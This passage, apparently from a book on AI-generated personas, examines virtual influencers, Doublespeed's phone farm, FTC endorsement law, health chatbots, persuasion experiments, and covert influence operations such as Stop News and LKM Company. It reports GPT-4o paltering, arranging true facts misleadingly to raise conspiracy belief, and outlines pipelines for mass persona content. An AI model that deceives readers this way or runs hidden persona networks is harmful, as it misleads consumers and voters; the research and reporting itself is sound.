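A virtual influencer is a computer-made character with its own social media account. Kandangwa (2026), in *These 5 ‘influencers’ are taking over social media*, presents several, among them Shudu Gram, Milla Sofia and a grandmother who is supposedly friendly with the Biebers. With a clear label, the character works much like a cartoon mascot. The label has to be on the post because someone scrolling through a feed may never open the profile. Even with a label, a virtual influencer who says that a face cream softened her skin is describing an experience nobody had, and readers can't tell from the word "AI" that the manufacturer paid for the post.

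A character can also promote a real person. Torpey (2026), in *AI Comedians Are Stealing Jokes on Instagram to Sell OnlyFans Subscriptions*, describes "Tiffany Sloane", an AI comedian whose account reportedly gained 360,000 followers in three weeks. Its profile linked to what seemed to be a real woman's page on OnlyFans, a subscription site. Working comics complained that accounts like this one had taken their sets and had AI characters perform them. Fans who subscribed might be paying a real woman because they liked an invented comedian who told other people's jokes.

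Synthetic presenters are artificial figures that deliver sales pitches on video. Elmarhar (2026), in *The Next Influencer Trying to Sell You Something on TikTok*, describes a live stream in which an AI host smiles, answers questions and shows off a pair of sneakers. Viewers can tell that they are watching a sales pitch, but may think the host is a person. Other presenters are authorised copies of real celebrities. According to TechRound's *Why Are So Many Mega Influencers Creating AI Clones To Replace Them?*, Rich Sparkle Holdings believed that an avatar of the TikTok star Khaby Lame could sell over $4 billion of products a year. Four months later, the company's shares had fallen more than 90% from their January high. The fall is a reason to treat sales forecasts in this business with caution, though it doesn't prove that the avatar can't sell.

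Automatic replies raise the same doubt about human presence, especially when they come from an influencer, because followers value a reply as a sign that the influencer read their comment. Few people mind if software answers a question about delivery times from a brand's account. *From Memory to Behavior* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers followers' comments in a particular influencer's manner. It draws facts, habits of speech and typical reactions from the influencer's old replies. Each reaction links a situation to a feeling and a response, for example a hostile comment to anger and a sharp rebuff. When a new comment arrives, the system adds the three most relevant entries of each kind to the prompt.

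Another model graded the results. For the study's main influencer, the average score for speaking style rose from 46 with a simple prompt to 59 with the new method, and the score for reactions rose from 71 to 78. Factual accuracy was already about 96 and did not improve. The grades agreed only moderately with human judgement, but they suggest that getting the facts right is much easier than sounding like the person. Sellers may already be using something similar without disclosing it. *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) describes personalised replies and voice notes that make it hard to tell whether a human is involved.

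### Invented salespeople

Fake salespeople predate personas generated by language models. *This salesperson does not exist*, a 2022 Stanford research note, examined 1,003 fake LinkedIn accounts with computer-generated faces, used for lead generation (finding potential customers). The researchers recognised three tactics also used in covert propaganda: plausible biographies for invented people, artificial profile photographs, and paying outside organisations to manage the accounts.

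These accounts used false identities, but a sales message on LinkedIn is recognizable as one, so the recipient can be on guard. A recommendation from an invented customer removes that protection because it seems to come from someone with nothing to gain.

### Doublespeed

The best-documented business of this kind is Doublespeed, a San Francisco startup founded in 2025. It received $1 million from an accelerator programme run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). a16z's *Doublespeed* page lists four employees and claims that one person can do the work of a 30-person creative team at a tenth of the cost.

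Maiberg (2025) described the service in *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media. Clients paid between $1,500 and $7,500 a month for a dashboard that generated videos and slideshows and published them through the company's accounts. The most expensive plan allowed 3,000 posts a month, or $2.50 a post. AI produced the accounts and the content, and a human did the last 5% as "touch up" work. The most successful posts served as training data for later ones. Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder, said that one client had gained 4.7 million views in under four weeks with 15 accounts.

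Doublespeed ran the accounts from a phone farm, a large bank of real smartphones, and openly said it wanted its content to look human to the platforms' algorithms. Lakhani also said the company did not support "political efforts". That policy is a choice of customers, because the same method can promote politicians as well as shops, as it did in the Kenyan case.

404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*, from December 2025, draws on an anonymous hacker who could access about 1,100 phones and supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. About 200 of the accounts were promoting products, and most of their posts that 404 Media reviewed did not disclose that they were advertisements. It was unclear whether the other accounts had ever promoted anything. The hacker had reported the security flaw to the company running the phone farm on 31 October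 and still had access when the story was published.

The products included language-learning and dating apps, a Bible app, supplements and a massager. An account named Chloe Davis had posted almost 200 slideshows of a middle-aged woman, usually discussing her ailments. Each ended with a picture of somebody using a massage roller made by Vibit. Another account, supposedly belonging to a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that the supplements industry was a scam while promoting a moringa supplement from the brand Rosabella. Vibit did not respond to 404 Media, and Rosabella denied using Doublespeed or any AI-generated accounts.

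By the four questions in the previous chapter, these accounts misled people about the speaker, the payment and whether a human was present, and could also mislead them about how many customers agreed. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical survey for an advocacy group, shows several nearly identical Doublespeed accounts that complain of medical problems and then list cures, including a client's foam roller. It also quotes Lakhani calling older people "the best niche" for AI content. Lakhani said that in earlier work with supplements, brands had asked for extremely crazy claims, and that such promotion should be "kind of illegal".

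The platforms' response was limited. TikTok said that its rules require labels on realistic AI-generated content, and it added them to the accounts that a 404 Media reporter had flagged. Viewers could then learn that Chloe Davis was artificial, but not that a company was paying for her posts. Reddit said that the service would violate its terms. In another case, TikTok deleted an account that used AI-made slideshows about North Korea to advertise an anti-ageing supplement. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Pro-North Korean TikToks Are Also Bizarre Ads for Supplements* reports that several days later another account was posting similar content, including a video with more than 3 million views.

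Doublespeed was still operating in April 2026, when a hacker got into its systems again and tried to make its accounts post memes calling its investor the "antichrist", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*. By July, the company claimed a waiting list of about 6,000 companies, according to a New York Magazine profile cited in *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism* (Dellinger, 2026). Its profiles still needed human input, although its sales pitch called them "autonomous creators". No regulator appears to have taken public action against the company.

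### Invented doctors and paid affiliates

Doublespeed controlled its own accounts, so it is fairly easy to say who was responsible for them. A lawsuit over Rosabella products involves a looser arrangement, in which independent creators made TikTok videos and earned a commission on each sale. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* reports that the supplement company Humann sued its rival Ambrosia Brands in February 2026 over hundreds of these videos. The complaint alleges that all or nearly all of the "doctors" in them were AI-generated.

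One of these creators, Harry Chang, explained the method on YouTube. Chang took a script from another account, changed it to present the supplement as a long-standing remedy from Africa or Asia, and used AI tools to generate two female characters to deliver it. The video got 1.3 million views, and Chang claimed to have earned $67,420. Chang also recommended matching the character's age to the buyer's, saying that older viewers trust people like themselves. Fake expertise makes such a pitch worse, because viewers give a doctor's advice more weight than a stranger's.

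Humann says that Ambrosia coached the creators through a private chat channel. Ambrosia answers that the complaint contains no facts that plausibly show the company induced or materially contributed to what they did. The outcome matters beyond supplements, because if a brand can pay commissions on fake testimonials without being liable for them, it can get the benefits of a persona network while hundreds of freelancers carry the legal risk. But a brand can't check every video that a stranger makes in the hope of a commission, so how much Ambrosia knew and encouraged is central.

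### Where consumer law draws the line

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides explain how that ban applies when an advertisement seems to express the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. The advertisement must clearly disclose any connection between the endorser and the seller, such as payment, that the audience would not expect and that would affect how much they trust the endorsement. Since the FTC last updated the guides in July 2023, the definition of an endorser has included those that only appear to be individuals, so it covers virtual influencers. The guides interpret the law but do not set penalties.

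The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, deals with the narrower problem of fake reviews and testimonials and allows civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. Dudukovich (2026), in *Seeing Stars*, notes that the FTC can now go straight to federal court over the practices the rule lists. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) counts six bans in the rule. Two of them matter most for persona networks.

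The first bans businesses from creating or selling a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. A testimonial here means any promotional message that consumers are likely to take for a customer's real opinion or experience. The ban therefore covers a post in which an invented woman says that a massage roller helped her back, as well as star ratings on a shop's website. A client that buys such testimonials also breaks the rule if it knew or should have known that they were false. If a court counted each of 200 slideshows of this kind as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $10.6 million, although courts can set a much lower one.

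The other ban covers selling, buying and using fake signs of popularity, as BCLP's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026) notes. Followers, views and likes count as fake if they come from bots or from accounts of people who do not exist. The ban applies only if the buyer or seller knew, or had reason to know, that they were fake, and the purpose was to misrepresent someone's influence for commercial gain. A persona network could therefore break the rule even if its accounts only liked a client's posts.

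Enforcement of the FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule began slowly. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls the first public enforcement action under the rule. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that on 11 May 2026 the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general filed a complaint against Premium Home Service, seeking civil penalties among other things. Newsroom America (2026) reports that in October a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of false promises to sextortion victims and of deceptive reviews. In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over several FTC claims, including, according to Newsroom America, that it had suppressed negative reviews. None of these companies is known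 for running generated personas.

In December 2025, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the FTC reopened and cancelled its 2024 settlement order with Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant included a feature for generating consumer reviews. DLA Piper (2025) calls it exceptionally rare for the FTC to do this on its own initiative. The change fits the view that regulators should deal with how software is used and leave the software itself alone. It does not obviously help a company that publishes finished testimonials through its own accounts, because the rule covers anyone who creates or sells them.

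Since June 2026, New York law has required anyone who produces an advertisement that they know contains a synthetic performer to disclose this conspicuously. A synthetic performer is a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performance but is not recognisable as any real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law would apply to Chloe Davis but probably not to an avatar of Khaby Lame. It does not cover personas that appear only in text, and it does not require the advertisement to name its sponsor.

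The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from posing as consumers and from submitting or commissioning false reviews and endorsements. Member states enforce it, and in coordinated cross-border cases their laws must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned. In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar bans. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to enforce them without first going to court, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

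The table applies these rules to each use. It leaves aside general duties to label AI content, which are a separate branch of law.

| Use | FTC guides and rule | New York's law | EU and UK consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written advertisement under a brand's name | Legal if its claims are true | Applies only if it shows a synthetic performer | Legal if its claims are true |
| Labelled virtual influencer | Must disclose payment; must not claim experience it never had | Advertisements need a label if the character looks human | Must make the commercial purpose clear |
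| Synthetic presenter | Legal as an open sales pitch; an invented customer's testimonial is not | Needs a label unless viewers can recognise a real performer | Legal as an open sales pitch; posing as a consumer is not |
| Automatic replies from a brand's account | Legal if truthful | Does not cover text | Legal if truthful |
| Unlabelled "ordinary user" | Fake testimonial with a hidden sponsor | Needs a label if the persona appears in pictures or video | Illegal posing as a consumer |
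| Invented review | Illegal | Does not cover text | Illegal |

In borderline cases, whether an AI-generated persona is deceptive depends on context. Television commercials have long used actors to play delighted customers, and an AI-generated family is no worse if viewers can see that they are watching a commercial. The same family becomes a fake testimonial when it appears in a social media feed as a real family's holiday video. An AI label alone would not fix the problem, because viewers still would not know whether anyone had bought the product.

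### Whether undisclosed promotion is harmless

Someone could object that a few thousand more invented customers should change very little if everyone already discounts what they read. On this view, advertising has always exaggerated, people know it, and the law tolerates vague boasts such as "the best coffee in town". The founder of Floodify, a firm that artificially boosts online trends, told Vulture that 90% of what people see on the internet is advertising in disguise, a remark that Dellinger repeats.

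People can discount a message for being an advertisement only if they know that it is one. Readers can tell that a café praising its own coffee is advertising, but they may not realize that a post from an invented customer is too. The invented customer also usually makes a more specific claim, such as that a roller relieved a bad back. Readers who believe the claim may waste their money, while those who have learned to distrust every recommendation lose the benefit of honest ones.

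A version of the earlier kettle example shows roughly how much less informative favourable posts become. Suppose that 80% of real buyers praise a good kettle and 40% praise a bad one, so that one honest favourable post doubles the odds that the kettle is good. Now suppose that nine posts in ten come from operators who praise everything. The chance that a random post is favourable is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 for a good kettle and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 for a bad one. A favourable post then multiplies the odds by only 0.98/0.94, or about 1.04, so even a perfectly sceptical reader learns almost nothing from it. Praise from honest customers, the best advertisement for a good kettle, no longer does much to help other buyers or the maker. The damage would be this large if the 90% figure were right.

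A better defence of generated personas is that they merely replace human ones. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found thousands of videos that praised AI study apps without disclosing that they were paid promotions. Most featured young women who presented themselves as students. Banning invented students would leave these real ones in place. Hiding the payment is equally wrong in both cases, and the endorsement rules treat it that way. But a real student has tried the app, or at least could have, and risks their reputation if it turns out to be useless, while an operator can replace a discredited persona the same day.

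It is unclear how much money consumers lose to such promotion, since view counts and creators' boasts are poor evidence of losses. The harm also depends heavily on the product. Someone who downloads a mediocre language app because of a fake student loses a few dollars and some time, but someone with a liver complaint who trusts an invented doctor may put off seeing a real one. The supplement itself may also be dangerous. The Food and Drug Administration has announced a recall of Rosabella products over extensively drug-resistant salmonella.

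## Public-information campaigns

In a public-information campaign, a public body tells people something true that they can act on. A recall notice like the one for Rosabella is a small example, and larger campaigns ask people to vaccinate their children or leave home before a flood. These campaigns differ from propaganda because the audience can see who is speaking, the content is accurate, and people can challenge it. A health agency informs the public when it publishes its evidence and corrects its mistakes, but it drifts into propaganda if it mentions only the convenient facts and deletes awkward questions, even if each fact is true. A generated persona can serve an honest campaign if its label names the agency and people can question what it tells them.

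### Labelled characters

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used two virtual characters to give health information. Fortune (2024) describes the first, Florence, as a virtual health worker from 2021 that gave basic information on COVID-19 and tobacco. WHO announced its successor, S.A.R.A.H., on 2 April 2024. It could talk about healthy habits and mental health at any hour in eight languages, according to the Saudi Medical Journal's *WHO unveils a digital health promoter harnessing generative AI for public health* (2024). Within three weeks, The Star's *AI-powered World Health chatbot is flubbing some answers* (2024) reported that S.A.R.A.H.'s advice wasn't always accurate. WHO's project page, *S.A.R.A.H*, now describes it as a proof of concept and a research prototype that is no longer in active public deployment. The page gives no figures on how many people used the character or whether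 their health improved.

Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026), in *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, found that people who thought WHO's chatbot Florence was competent also tended to see WHO as committed to dialogue, and that people who saw WHO this way were more inclined to get vaccinated. These are correlations, and people who already trust WHO may be more likely to rate its chatbot well.

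Using a persona as an official spokesperson is more cautious. In May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated figure who reads out consular announcements. Ministry staff write the text, so only the face and voice are synthetic. A code on each video links to the official written version. Emergency messages often need no persona. The US National Weather Service has used AI to translate its forecasts and warnings, but had to stop for several weeks in April 2025 because its contract with the translation company had lapsed.

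The best evidence on labelled health advice comes from two trials of chatbots about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in China to a chatbot or to the usual local promotion. After two weeks, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 parents in the other group. Most of these were bookings, and only 1.3% of the daughters in the chatbot group had received the injection. Parents with the chatbot were also much more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49% against 18%), but their stated willingness to vaccinate changed no more than in the other group. The chatbot may therefore have worked mainly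 by helping willing parents to act, and less by persuading reluctant ones.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) divided 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain among four groups, which received no message, government leaflets, or one of two versions of a chatbot. Parents spent at least three minutes with the leaflet or chatbot. Right afterwards, the leaflets raised the intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no message, and the chatbots by 0.48 and 0.33. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect, and no group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message.

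The two results are compatible. A chatbot did better than ordinary promotion, which many parents may have ignored, but no better than a good leaflet that people had to keep open for three minutes. Outside a trial, few parents give a leaflet that much attention, so a chatbot could still be useful if more people are willing to talk to it.

### Correcting false beliefs

Correcting a false belief is harder than giving advice, because the audience already believes something else. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether a language model could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons. The model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with the model, which argued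 against it, and rated their confidence again.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment, removing one feature at a time to see which mattered. In a study of 903 Americans, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the full conversation. It fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to the model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated one.

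A single tailored message, the version closest to a reply on social media, reduced confidence by 11.8 points, about four-fifths as much as the conversation after statistical adjustment. In a separate study of 1,290 people, the full conversation reduced confidence by 10.9 points, compared with 9.1 points when people were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. That difference was not statistically reliable, but the study could not have detected a gap smaller than six or seven points. Only forbidding the model to use evidence or reasoning clearly weakened the effect, reducing it to 3.8 points. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from facts, and an honest campaign probably loses little by admitting that it wants to persuade.

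The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue either for or against it. The standard model raised belief by 11.9 points or lowered it by 12.9. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it lowered belief by 11.2 points but raised it by only 4.8. Part of the remaining increase came from paltering, in which the model selected and arranged true statements in misleading ways. Requiring accuracy therefore favors correction, but only if the operator imposes that requirement, and checking each claim separately can miss paltering.

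All these participants had agreed to discuss their beliefs, but social network users receive corrections they didn't ask for, in front of other people. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of research on replies to hateful posts, found that such replies sometimes reduce hate and sometimes provoke more of it.

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) describes a live test on X. For four weeks in 2023, the team's software searched for Polish posts that attacked Ukrainian refugees and had GPT-4 draft replies, using summaries of 23 articles the team had checked. The prompt told GPT-4 to write as a Polish user with humanitarian values. People read all 1,282 drafts before posting and rejected 406, most often because the original post was not hate speech. The researchers posted 753 replies, left a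 similar set of hateful posts unanswered, and compared new likes per new view between the two sets over about six days.

For posts that started a discussion and gained at least ten more views, the rate of likes was 0.0266 with a reply and 0.0346 without, a fall of 23%. Among posts with at least 100 more views, the fall was only 8%, which could be due to chance. Replying had no reliable effect on hateful posts that were themselves replies. Fewer likes may mean that readers found the post less convincing, or that they didn't want to be seen agreeing with it. The rejected drafts are as important as the likes, because without human checks the system would have lectured more than 200 people who had posted nothing hateful.

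### A system for writing counter-narratives

Unlike a correction, which disputes a claim, a counter-narrative tries to replace the story around it. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, September 2026) presents a system that writes short replies to pro-Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine and optimises them for persuasiveness, emotional engagement or how likely people are to share them.

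The researchers first generated 390 replies, one for each combination of 13 rhetorical techniques, 10 writing styles and three common claims, and asked five students to choose between pairs of them. Repetition in an emotional style ranked highest for persuasiveness. The system then refined its prompts for 20 narratives. In each of up to 25 rounds, a model wrote a reply, and 18 simulated readers, modelled on real pro-Russian accounts, scored and criticised it. Another agent summarised the criticism, and a manager agent rewrote the prompt. Two human judges later preferred replies from the refined prompts to earlier ones in more than 80% of comparisons.

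In the final experiment, the simulated readers rated the persuasiveness of the pro-Russian narratives themselves. The average was 91.4 out of 100 for a narrative alone, 57.0 with a reply from an ordinary prompt and 49.8 with a refined reply. More than four-fifths of the drop came from having any reply at all. The refined prompts had also benefited from earlier feedback from simulations of the same 18 people. Simulated people can differ a good deal from real ones, as the surveys of synthetic respondents showed, so these scores are weak evidence that the replies would change anyone's mind.

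Kronfeld and colleagues posted nothing online, so no ordinary user saw the replies. They warn that live use could amplify the original narratives or cause a backlash, and that it would need human oversight, safeguards and compliance with platform rules. They acknowledge that the same loop could improve harmful messages. They published their code, data and experimental prompts, but withheld the refined prompts, the full list of techniques with definitions, and the profiles and posts on which the simulated readers were based. Withholding this material makes the system less convenient to copy, but a capable team could rebuild much of it from the description.

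A more serious problem is that the system does not reward accuracy, and the researchers did not check the facts in individual replies. They say that it excludes deceptive tactics, yet the best technique for emotional engagement was fear-mongering, and the best for sharing was card stacking (presenting only the evidence for one side). A public body that adopted the system's goals unchanged would be optimising for much the same things as a propagandist. It would also be neglecting accuracy, which the conspiracy experiments suggest works best.

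### Covert government personas

Governments have also used false identities for causes they considered good. In 2011 the United States signed a $2.8 million contract with Ntrepid, a web-security company, for software to manage invented people on foreign-language websites. The software was for Operation Earnest Voice, a programme of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. The specification called for 50 operators to run ten personas apiece, each with a detailed background and history. The programme had begun in Iraq, where it targeted forums that al-Qaeda members used, and its commander told Congress that it countered extremist ideology and amplified moderate voices. Each operator still had to write for ten personas, a task that now takes much less labour with language models.

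Later campaigns were less successful at staying hidden. In August 2022 the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described the pro-American network discussed in the first chapter, which used AI-generated profile pictures. Most of its posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19% of the accounts had over 1,000 followers. Meta later linked accounts it had removed to people associated with the US military.

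In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had run a more damaging operation during the pandemic, using fake accounts to discredit Chinese medical aid, including the Sinovac vaccine, among people in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X. The campaign spread to other regions and ended in mid-2021.

In August 2025, The Intercept reported on a list of technologies that US Special Operations Command wanted. The list included systems of AI agents that could influence foreign audiences and suppress dissenting arguments. It does not show that the command bought or used such a system.

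### Whether a good cause justifies hidden personas

A government that wants to promote vaccination or discourage terrorism could defend hidden personas like this:

1. The message is true, and people will be better off if they believe it.
2. Those who most need to hear it distrust officials and will reject it from an official source.
3. They will believe it if it seems to come from an ordinary person.
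4. The good this does outweighs the harm of deceiving them.
5. So the government may use hidden personas to spread the message.

A secret campaign is harder to keep truthful. Journalists could report S.A.R.A.H.'s mistakes because everyone knew the character belonged to WHO, which therefore had a reason to fix them. If a persona posing as a neighbour gives the wrong dose of a medicine, nobody knows whom to ask for a correction. The Philippine campaign shows how far a covert programme can depart from its government's public policy. The government behind it was promoting vaccines at home while frightening people abroad away from one. Its officials presumably thought that countering Chinese influence was a good cause.

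The claim about distrust is partly right. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were less likely to find a model persuasive when researchers had led them to see it as politically biased. But distrust doesn't make an open message useless. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, parents' average likelihood of vaccinating was only 27 out of 100 at the start, yet government leaflets persuaded them at least as much as the chatbots did. Officials can also work openly with doctors or religious leaders whom the audience does trust. However, defenders of hidden personas are thinking of people who refuse to take part in research, and those people may be much harder to reach.

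Two experiments tested whether people find an AI more convincing when they think it is human, and got different results. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told 955 people that they were talking either to an AI or to an "expert", and found no difference in how much their beliefs changed. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied 554 people in Britain and the United States, recruited for their negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points when people knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

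People may care more about the source when the subject is health, or attitudes to AI may have soured between the two studies. The measured gap may also overstate the real one, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and a real campaign can't exclude its sceptics. Still, this is the best evidence for the third premise, and it would be wrong to dismiss it. Neither experiment compared a hidden government persona with an open government message. Both varied whether the speaker seemed human, and a government can gain that advantage honestly by employing a human.

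Whether the benefits of a covert campaign outweigh its harms depends heavily on exposure. Suppose a covert network talks to 10,000 people and gains the full difference of 5.9 points with each of them, or 59,000 points in total. If there is an even chance of exposure, and the news would reach a million people, an average loss of 0.12 points among them would cancel the expected gain. These numbers are invented except for the 5.9, but news of the exposure can easily reach far more people than the campaign did.

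Deception can also do lasting damage. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination drive as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the story to discredit vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimates that vaccination rates then fell by 23 to 39% in districts with stronger support for Islamist parties. The comparison with generated personas is imperfect, because the CIA operation used real health workers and did not aim to promote vaccines. But it suggests that people may lose trust in honest vaccinators because of a deception by others.

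Someone also has to decide which causes are good. If the operator decides, the condition excludes almost nobody, since the Kenyan network's operator could have said that praising the energy minister served the public. Approval by a court or a legislature would be better, but the people being deceived are usually foreigners who have no say in the decision. A government that claims this right also has little ground to object when a rival does the same.

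The strongest argument for invented personas is that speaking openly is dangerous in some places, but a persona with no real person behind it protects nobody. A woman who criticises the Taliban from inside Afghanistan may be risking her life, and asking her to give her name would silence her. A pseudonym would protect her without inventing anyone. If even her writing style could identify her, a model could rewrite her words for a character labelled as speaking for real people who must stay anonymous.

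Hiding the sponsor is easier to defend when the danger falls on readers. In a country where people can go to prison for following a foreign broadcaster, a label that names the sponsor may endanger everyone who follows the account, and an ordinary-looking account with accurate news about an epidemic, for example, could save lives. Hiding the sponsor may be justified in such a case, but that doesn't justify running a hundred accounts that pretend to agree with one another, because readers can get the same news from one.

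## Covert political campaigns by states and hired firms

US Central Command still needed people to operate the persona software it bought in 2011. A client can now buy a whole campaign, operators included, from a private firm. Influence-for-hire firms range from content farms, which produce cheap articles in bulk, to expensive public relations agencies. Many of their clients are states or groups acting for states. Anthropic says hiring a firm appeals to these clients because they can plausibly deny having commissioned anything and don't have to build the operation themselves.

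An advertising agency's first covert political campaign costs it little more than another advertising campaign, because it already has most of what the work requires. It employs writers and designers, runs social media accounts for brands, and pays for software that schedules posts and counts responses. A political client can pay it through the same contracts, invoices and bank account as any other customer. With a language model, the agency no longer has to hire fluent writers for each country. Its ordinary customers keep it in business between elections.

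Weak quality control probably helps newcomers too. A shop that buys advertisements can check its sales, but the buyer of a covert campaign mostly sees figures supplied by the operator. The buyer can't easily bring in an auditor, and would be unwise to sue over a contract it wants to keep secret.

### Stoic and Stop News

Stoic was an early case involving language models. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia China and Israel* describes it as a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Some of its fake accounts posed as Jewish students. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) lists Stoic's activity among five operations that OpenAI had stopped in three months, the other four of which came from Russia, China and Iran. Stoic's staff used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and several websites. According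 to Michigan Public (2024), they also generated the personas and their biographies, and some of the activity targeted elections in India. OpenAI's announcement did not name a client.

All five operations mixed AI-generated text with posts their operators had written themselves or memes they had copied from elsewhere. Some operators carelessly published the model's refusals. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI had increased the volume and improved the translations but had not solved the main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

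OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of the operation behind Newstop Africa, the news brand whose operators also produced gambling advertisements. OpenAI had exposed the operation in October 2024. The activity originated in Russia and looked to OpenAI like the work of a marketing company. The French-language material criticised France and the United States for their role in Africa and praised Russia's. The English-language material criticised Ukraine and its supporters. The material appeared on social media and on websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain.

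To make a video, an operator gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and asked for a script, then a French translation, then hashtags and a description designed to rank well in searches. In the most elaborate cases, the operator cut the script into two-sentence pieces, had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each, and apparently used the prompts in another company's model. An AI-generated newsreader presented some of the videos. One caption contained a French grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so the company was probably running its French-language news channel without a French speaker to check the captions.

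The operation also seems to have invented business partners. In 2024 OpenAI rated it Category Three on the Breakout Scale, largely because several British websites appeared to have "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two. The apparent partnerships misled professional investigators, so they could easily mislead a client reading a progress report.

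A firm that loses access to one model can try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". That operation was most likely the influence-as-a-service business described in the first chapter.

### Seventy invented newsrooms

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, went further than Stop News. Anthropic traced about 70 sites posing as news outlets to the agency, in a case it calls GTG-54002. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on and shared the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists.

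The agency used Claude either to write original articles or to rewrite articles by real journalists. Every prompt specified the same data format, an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the site, so that software could publish the result automatically. The agency designed the articles to raise its sites in search rankings, which is routine work in digital advertising. It also had Claude slant the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, add politics to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

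Anthropic concluded that the agency took the side of whoever paid it. This is plausible, but Anthropic could not confirm any customer's identity. The best clue to who they were is a set of 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and its conflict with Rwanda. In the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas following its accounts had ties to Congo, and its Congolese news page was the operation's most popular account. Anthropic thinks one or more customers with a stake in the conflict may have been involved, but found no evidence that any government directed the work.

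However, those 318 articles made up less than 4% of the output. Some of the other 8,600 may have served other clients, and some may have been filler to make the sites look like real newspapers. Partisan articles that rank well in searches can also earn advertising money without any political client. Changing sides would fit a hired firm, but it would also fit a publisher that only wanted clicks in several countries.

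The sites looked independent, but investigators connected them to a single operator because the agency had registered their domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them all on the same infrastructure. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic found the Claude account while investigating influence operations in the region and banned it before the network had built a real audience.

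### An election platform for Malaysia

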